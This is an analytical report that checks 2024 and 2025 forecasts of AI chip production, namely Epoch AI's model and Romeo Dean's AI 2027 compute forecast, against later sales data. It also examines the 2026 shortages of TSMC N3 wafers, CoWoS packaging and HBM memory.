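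A range of supply estimates that is almost useless as a forecast can still be enough for a feasibility test, because supply only has to cover the trend. The median estimate of 9e29 FLOP is 4.5 times what the trend requires. Later estimates of growth for the largest language models are closer to fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3.1 405B, the trend would reach 5.9e29 FLOP, and the median would be only 1.5 times the requirement.

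Even growing fourfold a year, training compute would outpace the computing power of new chips, which grows about 2.3-fold a year in the model's middle case. If both rates continued, training compute would use up the remaining margin about three years after 2030. Its growth would then have to slow unless one developer used a larger share of the world's chips or trained for longer.

Epoch AI also estimated that if TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips, the largest training run would be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. This extreme case is useful because planned capacity depends on expected demand, as the packaging forecasts of 2023 had shown. But it assumes that packaging and memory production would expand enough to use all those wafers, and that phone makers would get none.

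### How the growth assumptions have done

Two years of outcomes are enough to check some of the model's inputs. The table compares Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions with its later estimates and, for packaging, with the capacity figures from the previous section.

| Quantity | Assumption in 2024 | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 sales in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s | Factor error 1.3–1.8 |
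| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 | Factor error 1.1 |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | 37,000, from 60% growth a year | 70,000–77,500 | Factor error 1.9–2.1 |
| Growth of Nvidia's die output | 1.3- to 2-fold a year | 2.0-fold in 2025 | At the top of the range |
| Growth of computing power sold | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.7-fold in 2025 | Inside the range |
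| Growth of leading-edge wafer output | 1.05- to 1.2-fold a year | about 1.2- to 1.3-fold | At or above the top |
| AI chips' share of leading-edge wafers | about 20%, 2024 to 2030 | 11–12% so far | Too early to score |

Packaging grew much faster than TSMC had planned, and faster than the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI also identified the right constraints for the study's first two years. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM then took its place.

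Growth in die output has to be calculated from chip sales, because a Blackwell B200 or B300 contains two large computing dies and an H100 only one. Based on the unit estimates in Epoch AI's sales data, the chips Nvidia sold contained about 2.6 million dies in the first nine months of 2024 and 5.3 million in the same months of 2025. This growth was at the top of the range, while the number of chips grew only about 1.25-fold, which is below it.

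Computing power per die rose about 1.4-fold over the same period, close to the assumed 44%, but part of that increase came from a smaller share of sales in 2025 going to the H20, a chip deliberately weakened for China. Among Nvidia's main products, a Blackwell die has only about 1.26 times the computing power of an H100 die, although the B200 came out about two years later. Nvidia made its chips faster largely by putting more silicon into each package. A model that multiplies die growth by the historical improvement per chip therefore counts some of this silicon twice, and that error could become large by 2030.

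Growth in total computing power is a better test of the model because it does not depend on how designers divide the silicon into chips. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, and its fit to quarterly sales since 2024 gives 2.5-fold growth a year. Both figures are slightly above the model's middle rate of 2.3-fold a year but within its range.

The same growth rates also predict the chip stock well when applied to actual sales. The stock grew by about 5.3 million H100e in 2024. With 60% die growth and 44% faster chips each year, it would reach about 47 million at the end of 2026, close to the roughly 50 million implied by current growth. The reconstruction in the earlier table reaches only 20 million by that date because it starts from 2 million H100s and leaves out other designers' chips. Most of the shortfall comes from this starting point.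 Epoch AI's own model may have started higher, so the comparison is better evidence for its growth range than for an error in its stock forecast.

The supply estimate for 2030 now looks low. The stock would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year to go from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 385 million by mid-2030, but it grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At the current rate, it would by mid-2027 pass the 79 million implied by the bottom of the range.

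The other half of the calculation errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI, the largest user among the frontier developers, had only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it split its computing that year about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Replacing the model's 33% with 10 to 15%, and its 80% with about half, cuts the median run from 9e29 to about 2e29 FLOP, which is no higher than the trend.

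The assumption about number formats has proved more accurate. Epoch AI expected developers to move to 8-bit training by 2030, and now believes the major developers already use it widely.

### The wafer ceiling

The study's treatment of logic wafers has held up least well, although AI chips have so far used less than 20% of leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11% of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, and its separate estimate for the chips of 2025 is 12%. Both figures are more than twice the 5% of N5 output that the 2024 study calculated for H100s, partly because they cover four designers and higher sales.

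Total wafer output also grew faster than expected. Epoch AI estimated that chips sold in 2025 used 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, about 90% of them from TSMC. TSMC was making 2.2 million a year in late 2023, so this implies growth of roughly 23 to 32% a year. Both figures come from dividing revenue by assumed prices, so they measure production rather than capacity. Some of the growth was a recovery from weak phone and PC sales in 2023.

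If AI chips start from a higher share of wafer supply, that supply could limit their production by 2030. At 12% of supply, AI chips used about 400,000 wafers for 2025. If die output grows 60% a year from there, they will need about 4.2 million in 2030. If wafer supply grows 5 to 20% a year, it will reach 4.3 to 8.3 million by then, and AI chips will take between half and nearly all of it. If die output instead keeps doubling each year, AI chips will need almost 13 million wafers, more than the whole supply even at 20% growth.

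Epoch AI says logic production limited AI chip supply less than packaging or memory did in 2024 and 2025 because AI chip designers can outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. Designers can gain wafers this way only while other customers still hold a large share. Epoch AI now expects leading-edge capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to the 3 nm process. In 2024, it discussed the possibility that AI chips would come to dominate leading-edge production, citing Apple's use of about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023 as a precedent, but it left this out of its main projection.

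### What has no outcome yet

Even a full record of the training runs of 2030 will only partly test the supply estimate. If a developer trains a model with 2e29 FLOP, that will show such a run was feasible, but if nobody does, the cause might equally be a lack of chips, money or interest. The median of 9e29 FLOP is even harder to test, because a developer would have to try to use every chip it could get.

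Several inputs also can't yet be checked against 2026 data. The latest sales figures show the growth of computing power but don't include a complete count of dies for the year, and there is no settled estimate of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. The assumed run length of two to nine months is difficult to check because developers rarely publish how long their largest runs take. The wafer total and the 20% share both cover 2024 to 2030, and four of those seven years have not begun.

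### Power as the first limit

Epoch AI expected electric power to limit training runs before chip supply did. It calculated that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 GW, some 200 times the 27 MW of Llama 3.1 405B's cluster, and that the best-supplied American developer could gather about 8 GW across several sites by 2030. So far, chips have been the tighter limit, as packaging and then memory held back output in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in each of those years, to 1.9 GW, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. The largest sites are now approaching 1 GW, so growth of about 1.6-fold a year would bring one site to 6 GW by the end of 2030. Power could still become the first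 limit at that scale, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and American power projects were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection when Epoch AI made its forecast.

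## The AI 2027 chip-production forecast of April 2025

Epoch AI's 2024 model gave a fifty-fold range for the largest training run of 2030. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, gave a single figure for each year through 2027, so most of it can already be checked against outcomes. Dean (2025) expected the world's chip stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

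Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses human researchers. The forecast's estimates of chip production and distribution depend little on that scenario. Automated chip design raises the average 2027 chip's speed per unit of silicon from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's in the forecast, which adds only about 5 million H100e to that year's output.

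### Two growth rates multiplied

The 2.25 figure is roughly the product of 1.35-fold yearly growth in chip efficiency (computing power per unit area of silicon) and 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production (total area of AI silicon). Dean measures that area in H100-sized chips, so the second die in Nvidia's B200 counts as production, not efficiency. This avoids the double counting in Epoch AI's 2024 model.

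The forecast's 1.35-fold annual gain in chip performance per unit area is Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans, expecting the Rubin chip to reach 6e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, six times the H100's speed, on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit area in three years, or 1.36-fold a year. The check depends almost entirely on Rubin, because Blackwell gained only 1.25-fold in about two years. Dean's average chip for 2026 is 1.64 times as efficient as an H100, which is above Blackwell's level, but Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

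Multiplying these rates gives the growth rate of yearly output. The stock grows at the same rate only after output has grown steadily for some years. In Dean's yearly table, output and the stock both grow about 2.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2027.

### Where the 1.65 comes from

Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production. TSMC had reportedly expanded packaging 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024 and planned to grow it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. HBM production lines had also reportedly expanded 2.5-fold, and SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold a year. Dean assumed the suppliers would beat their plans and double output every year.

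Dean then divided the factor of 2 by 1.2 because manufacturing was getting harder. New packaging methods could lower yields and force TSMC to change its production lines, and memory makers were moving from stacks of 8 dies to stacks of 12 and 16. The result is 1.67, which Dean gives as 1.65.

The forecast names physical inputs, as a supply model would, but its calculation contains no tool orders, floor space or planned wafers per month. The doubling is a judgment about a growth rate, somewhere between the previous year's 2.5 and the 1.6 that suppliers had announced. The 1.2 is also a judgment, and applying it brings the answer almost back to the suppliers' figure. Packaging and memory receive the same two numbers, so the model cannot show which will run short first.

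Both factors in the forecast are therefore extrapolated rates, and a cruder extrapolation gives nearly the same totals. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, 10 million H100e in March 2025 would grow to 19 million by the end of 2025, 43 million by the end of 2026 and 99 million by the end of 2027. Dean's figures for the same dates are 18, 40 and 100 million.

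Knowing the industry still helped Dean choose the right inputs, since packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks of 2025. The assumed doubling of both was also about right for that year. The reduction has less support, because Nvidia's sales of computing dies doubled and its Blackwell dies are about as large as the H100's, so its use of silicon also doubled.

### Scoring the yearly table

The next table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's sales estimates, in millions of H100e. The 2026 outcomes are projections.

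| Year | New chips, Dean | New chips, Epoch AI | Factor error | Stock at year end, Dean | Stock at year end, Epoch AI | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 13 | 1.2 | 18 | about 20 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | 25 | about 30 | 1.2 | 40 | about 50 | 1.25 |
| 2027 | 60 | – | – | 100 | – | – |

The first two rows were estimates of the past when Dean published them. The stock for 2023 is too high mainly because Dean assumed that 2 million H100e existed before that year, about four times a rough estimate from Nvidia's growth rate. The mistake mattered little by the time the forecast began. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 9.6 million H100e at the end of March 2025, against Dean's 10 million.

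The 2026 total of about 50 million H100e assumes that the stock keeps growing at Epoch AI's latest rate. If new capacity instead keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, 33 million H100e are added in 2026, for a total of 53 million. Dean's forecast of 40 million is somewhat below both totals, but within the uncertainty of the sales estimates.

The date of the outcome data matters almost as much. Epoch AI's table of January 2026 adds up to 18.1 million H100e, so Dean's 18 million would have seemed exact at the time, but most of the table's figures for the last quarter covered only about a month of sales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million and the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so it probably relies on an early version of the same data and is not an independent check.

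The two growth rates can be roughly tested separately for 2025. The big American designers used about 400,000 logic wafers for that year's chips. At Dean's figure of 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, that is equivalent to about 11 million chips, compared with a forecast of 9 million. Computing power per unit of silicon area was 1.1 to 1.2 times the H100's, close to the 1.22 Dean expected, so the forecast's small error came from underestimating the quantity of silicon.

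Extending the latest growth rate would have been slightly more accurate. Dean estimated that output rose 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and repeating that rate gives a stock of 21 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 52 million at the end of 2026. The better result was partly luck, because the same method would have given about 29 million for 2025 with Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 and 2024, which leave out some designers in 2023.

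Two thirds of the growth that Dean forecast falls in 2027 and has not happened yet. The stock now has to double within a year to reach 100 million. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass that figure around the end of September 2027 and reach 130 million by December. Other forecasts support the 100 million figure only if they were made independently. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on Dean's.

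### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's figures are for delivered chips, but Dean calls the forecast stock "available" and evidently treats all of it as running, since the electricity demand forecast is the stock multiplied by the power per chip. For 2026, 40 million H100e at 700 watts each is 28 gigawatts, close to the published 29. Whether the forecast was too low or too high depends on whether one counts all delivered chips or only those running.

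| Delay between sale and use | Running at the end of 2025 | Factor error | Running at the end of 2026 (projected) | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 1.1 | 50 million H100e | 1.25 |
| One quarter | 16 million | 0.9 | 39 million | 1.0 |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 0.7 | 31 million | 0.8 |

Chips sold are a better test of the production model than chips running, because a chip waiting in a warehouse has already used packaging and memory. Only running chips can be used for training. If chips start running two quarters after they are sold, 100 million H100e could be sold by September 2027 but would not all be running until March 2028.

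### Growth at the leading company

Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the world's chips to grow about 1.5-fold a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. With the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year, the company's own computing power would grow 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4-fold a year. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead.

OpenAI's computing power grew faster in 2025 than Dean forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 4.5-fold, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e. The 90% interval for the second figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million, so if the first is right, growth was between 3.2- and 5.7-fold, and Dean's rate is near the bottom of that range. Dean's forecast of the level was more accurate. It gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e for the months around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, which is lower than Epoch AI's estimate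 by a factor of 1.1. The level was close despite the slower growth because Dean started from a higher estimate for 2024, 460,000 H100e.

Dean's forecast of OpenAI's share of all chips sold was almost exactly right. The share rose from 5.6% to 8.7% during 2025, or 1.55-fold. The extra growth came from the world's stock of chips, which grew 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's 2024 model had used a lab share of 33%, based on Google's whole fleet. Dean started from OpenAI's spending on rented computers, and assumed that Google used only about 30% of its chips to develop advanced AI.

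There is no full count for 2026 yet, but spending gives an indication. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Dean had expected 2.4-fold for the leading company. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, as Dean assumed, Anthropic's computing power is growing 5.6-fold a year and OpenAI's 4.2-fold. That assumption may not hold this year, because rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar bought no more computation than a year earlier, computing power would grow only as fast as spending, which puts Anthropic above Dean's 3.4-fold and OpenAI below it.

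The forecast's spending figures are harder to score because there are two sets of them. One table has the leading company spending $12.5 billion on computing in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, while another has it spending $16 billion and $40 billion. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 spending on cloud computing at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

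Dean also forecast how many chips particular companies would buy in 2025. The table adds those purchases to Dean's estimates for the end of 2024.

| Company | Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, chips owned | 4.0 million H100e | about 5 million | 1.25 |
| Meta, chips owned | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.85 |
| xAI, chips used | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 0.4 |

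The forecast for xAI was the worst of the three. Dean divided the roughly $30 billion that the company had announced for AI servers in 2025 by $23,000 per H100e, which gives 1.3 million new H100e. For the other purchases, Dean also started from announced budgets but estimated what fraction of each would go to AI servers.

These budgets do not fit well with the production forecast. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI would together have bought 9.7 million of the 11 million H100e made in 2025. That leaves 12% for all other buyers, who by Dean's estimates had held about 36% of the stock. If those buyers had also bought 36% of the new chips, the total would have been 15 million. Actual sales were about 13 million, halfway between that total and the 11 million calculated from growth rates. Comparing the forecast's budgets with its production total would have shown that 11 million was probably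 too low.

### The authors' own grading

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The report expresses quantitative results as a pace of progress, which is 1 if a quantity moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The pace across all quantitative predictions was about 0.65. Compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as a possible exception.

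Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. This gave figures between 0.58 and 0.66. Counting each prediction equally raises the mean to 0.75 and the median to 0.84. The authors preferred the lower figures because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute.

Pace compares actual with predicted growth since the forecast began, so unlike factor error it ignores mistakes in the starting value. Dean expected the stock to grow 1.8-fold between March and December 2025, but it grew about 2.1-fold according to sales figures. The ratio of the logarithms of actual and predicted growth gives a pace of 1.25. Dean's forecast for the end of the year was off by a factor of only 1.1, because his slightly high starting value partly offset his underestimate of growth.

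The possible exception is a large one. Dean forecast a run called Agent-0 that would use 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, and a successor, Agent-1, that would use 4e27 by February 2026. For Agent-1 the calculation is

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = 650,000 H100e

At about 30% utilisation, these chips would perform 4e27 FLOP in eight months. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, an eighth as much. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. It called its uncertainty extremely wide, and outside estimates of recent runs conflict.

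If that guess is right, the error must be near the end of the calculation, since the chip stock and OpenAI's share of it were both close to the forecast. The most likely source is the 40% figure. Dean estimated it as the share of a company's compute used for all training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, but the forecast assigns that whole share to one model for eight months. For 2024, Dean had assumed that OpenAI would do a single pretraining run of about 3e26 FLOP, using 100,000 H100s for four months, in addition to other training.

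### The claim that wafers would not run short

Dean considered logic wafers "very unlikely" to limit chip production before 2028. Dean estimated from TSMC's revenue and prices that the company had made 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips. AI chips had used the equivalent of about 2 million of these chips, or 3%. Dean wrote that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of the capacity by 2027, without counting new factories.

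The arithmetic is slightly generous, because four doublings from 2 million give 32 million chips, or 46%. Dean's yearly table also puts 2023 AI production at 3 million H100-sized chips, and four doublings from there would take 69%. The forecast itself has production growing more slowly than that, and the next table shows the shares it implies.

| Year | AI silicon, in H100-sized chips | Share of 2023 capacity | Share if capacity grows 15% a year |
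|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 4% | 4% |
| 2025 | 9 million | 13% | 10% |
| 2026 | 16 million | 23% | 15% |
| 2027 | 25 million | 36% | 20% |

The forecast has so far been about right on AI chips' share of leading-edge output. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are between 10 and 12%, and the forecast implied 10% with Dean's assumed expansion. But it was a mistake to treat a modest share as proof of ample supply, because logic wafers became scarce in 2026 while AI chips were still far below 40% of the combined capacity.

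Dean also cited the spare capacity on TSMC's lines in 2023. AI chips could use that capacity without taking wafers from other customers only while phone and PC sales stayed weak, and the forecast does not estimate how much capacity other customers would need. In the forecast, limited wafer supply also slows the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If AI chips would use at most 40% of capacity in 2027, Dean must have expected wafers to become a constraint well before AI chips took all of them, so a share below 40% could not rule out a shortage in 2026 either.

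AI chips have probably needed more silicon than Dean expected, too. About 30 million new H100e in 2026 would take 18 million H100-sized chips at the efficiency Dean forecast for that year. At Blackwell's efficiency, they would take 24 million, almost the number forecast for 2027. The actual number is probably closer to 24 million because Rubin arrives so late in the year.

Dean's 40% covers N5 and N3 wafers together, whereas many of the shares analysts have since published cover N3 alone, so they are not directly comparable. The 25 million H100-sized chips forecast for 2027 would need about 890,000 wafers, or 36% of the combined N5 and N3 output of 2023. Making them all on N3 would take 56% of TSMC's N3 output at the end-of-2025 rate of about 1.6 million wafers a year. An N3 share above 40% would therefore not contradict Dean's number. But the combined figure hides how much N3 capacity is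 available, which matters to designers because a chip designed for N3 cannot be made on a free N5 line. Dean expected Nvidia's main product to move to N3 in late 2026.

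## The 2026 shortage of logic wafers and memory

In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had said "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). When he asked them about electricity, they replied that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM for their AI chips, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Because that share was so small, wafers had looked like the least likely of the three inputs to run short, and forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 largely discounted them.

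### How Epoch AI reconstructed 2025

Epoch AI derives these shares from its chip sales data. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first assigns each chip to the quarter when its parts were probably used. For packaging and memory, it assigns two thirds of the chips sold in a quarter to the quarter before. It then adds chips that designers had made but not sold, converts the total into wafers and memory, and divides by estimated world supply. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

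Unsold chips are the hardest part to estimate. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished ones and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of this inventory to AI chips and divides that share by the cost of making one. For example, an H200 costs about $3,480 to make, so 700,000 unsold H200s account for $2.4 billion. Epoch AI also assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging, and had therefore used memory as well as logic. Dividing Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down on H20 chips by their estimated cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches outside reports and supports the cost estimates.

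| Input | Four designers' share, 2024 | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | – | 87% | 53% | 59% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |

Epoch AI has used two different lags between TSMC making the logic and the chip being sold. The table's 10% for logic in 2025 assumes a lag of 10 weeks, while a lag of 16 weeks gives 12% because it compares the same wafers with an earlier, smaller supply.

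Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled in 2025 while the market doubled. Its Blackwell chips carried more memory, and American export restrictions reduced China's purchases starting in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the rules took effect, which probably explains much of the 36% of supply that Epoch AI could not assign to the four designers in the last quarter of 2024. The unassigned share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

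The annual shares are more reliable than the quarterly ones, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*. The estimate that the four designers used 97% of HBM in the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on Epoch AI's decision to assign all of Nvidia's unfinished chips and 70% of its raw materials to that quarter.

A high share of HBM also does not by itself show a shortage. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by sales, and AI chips are the main use for HBM, so the designers' share would be high even if memory makers had unused capacity. For the same reason, a low share of logic wafers shows only that other customers bought most of them.

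### Why a 12% share was compatible with a shortage

The AI chips of 2025 mostly used TSMC's N5 family. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026), described the whole industry moving to N3 at once. Nvidia was switching from Blackwell to Rubin, Google to its seventh-generation TPU and Amazon to Trainium3, while AMD had already moved. The processors and networking chips used alongside AI chips in data centres were moving too. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

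This is compatible with Epoch AI's 12% because TSMC makes far fewer N3 wafers than N5 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 1.28 million N3 wafers and 2.17 million N5 wafers in 2025. The next table shows how AI's share would change if all AI chips moved to N3 while TSMC's output stayed the same.

| Wafers used for AI chips | Share of N5 and N3 output combined | Share of N3 output if all are N3 |
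|---|---|---|
| 400,000, as in 2025 | 12% | 31% |
| 800,000 | 23% | 63% |

A shortage begins long before AI's share reaches 100%, because makers of phones and PCs had already ordered much of N3's capacity. The 63% is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026, but partly by coincidence. SemiAnalysis also counts processors and networking chips, and it expected Nvidia to sell more Blackwells, which use N5, than Rubins that year.

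TSMC's revenue shows the same move from 5 nm to 3 nm wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned about a fifth less from 3 nm wafers than from 5 nm wafers. By the third quarter of 2026, it earned 18% more from 3 nm than from 5 nm, according to the revenue shares in a Chinese transcript of its October call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

### Clean rooms and new factories

TSMC could not add N3 capacity as quickly as it had added packaging capacity, because it had spare floor space for packaging but lacked clean rooms for N3. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for two years. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

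The company had also started late. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and it normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached a planned level. Wei announced an exception for N3 in April, with three new factories:

- Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the second half of 2027
- Japan, in 2028

In October he brought Arizona forward to the third quarter of 2027 and added another factory in Tainan for the first half of 2028.

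Meanwhile, TSMC has been getting more wafers from its existing factories. It converts N5 tools to N3 and moves some production steps to other sites, and SemiAnalysis expected N3 lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. The gains seem large. If wafers still make up about 85% of TSMC's revenue, as they did in late 2025, its 3 nm revenue rose from $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Unless prices rose very steeply, most of that increase came from extra wafers. A supply model that adds N5 and N3 together would miss part of the gain, because each converted tool adds capacity to N3 and removes it from N5.

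AI designers can also take wafers from other customers, but the gain is one-time. Raising their share of N3 output from just under 60% to 86% gives them about 1.45 times as many wafers without any new capacity. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only 16%.

### Memory

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio will approach four with HBM4, which arrived in 2026. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. At three to four times the area per bit, those bits would need 22 to 28% of the DRAM wafer area.

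Memory per chip is rising as well. Nvidia's move from the first Blackwell chips to Blackwell Ultra and Rubin raises it by 50%, and SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Google and Amazon are moving from HBM stacks of 8 dies to stacks of 12. HBM supply can therefore grow quickly without the number of AI chips growing much.

Memory makers could shift more DRAM wafers to HBM, but by March they had little reason to. HBM used to be clearly more profitable than ordinary DRAM. The shortage then raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that its margins approached or exceeded those on existing HBM contracts. SemiAnalysis concluded that buyers would have to pay more for extra HBM, probably from 2027, when new prices took effect.

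Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free wafers for HBM, but those wafers would hold fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers could hold only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM, or 20 to 27% of HBM demand. SemiAnalysis expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15%, and thought the memory makers had already planned for it.

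### Moving phone wafers to AI chips

SemiAnalysis expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. It estimated that if TSMC moved a quarter of these, about 109,000 wafers, to AI, they would be enough for roughly 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, perhaps because each Rubin also needs a share of the N3 processors and networking chips in its rack.

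The extra Rubins would also need memory and packaging:

| Input | Needed for 0.7 million Rubins | Compared with supply |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 109,000 | 25% of phone makers' N3 wafers in 2026 |
| HBM, at 288 GB per chip | 200 million GB | about 5% of HBM demand in 2026 |
| CoWoS wafers, at 14 chips per wafer | 50,000 | about two weeks' output at the end of 2026 |

The packaging row uses Epoch AI's assumption that capacity will reach 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. The row is a minimum because it is calculated with 14 large interposers per wafer, the most that can fit by area.

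Neither requirement looks impossible, and weak phone sales would free DRAM as well as N3 wafers. But the gain would be modest. If a Rubin has six times the computing power of an H100, as Dean expected, 0.7 million Rubins would equal 4.2 million H100e, about 14% of the roughly 30 million the industry is on course to add in 2026. SemiAnalysis called moving a quarter of phone wafers an extreme scenario. Moving 5% would add about 0.1 million Rubins.

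### Whether packaging had eased

SemiAnalysis wrote in March that CoWoS packaging was still tight but easing, and that wafers had become the main bottleneck. In July, TSMC's Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Bajarin repeated the point that month but relied on TSMC for it, so this is not independent confirmation.

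Both descriptions can be right. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC plans its packaging around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without wafers would earn nothing. If wafer supply and packaging capacity are each enough for 30 million H100e, increasing only one produces no more chips, and customers will experience both as shortages. Wei was answering an analyst's question about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging method, which he welcomed because TSMC can sell more wafers if another company packages them.

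Wafers were probably in shorter supply than packaging. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for chips at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50%, Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". Investors in June estimated the packaging shortfall at only about 20%, and it had nearly closed by August. In July, Wei also mentioned a shortage of chip testers, which most supply models leave out.

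### The outlook at the end of 2026

郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said in October that TSMC's supply gap was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction and expected to more than double yearly capacity for N2, its newest process, in 2027. That should help N3 indirectly, since SemiAnalysis's 86% figure depends partly on phone makers moving to N2.

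*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. The company's third-quarter revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80%. Output cannot have grown nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to the volume of memory in 2026, and converting HBM supply from dollars to units requires up-to-date prices.

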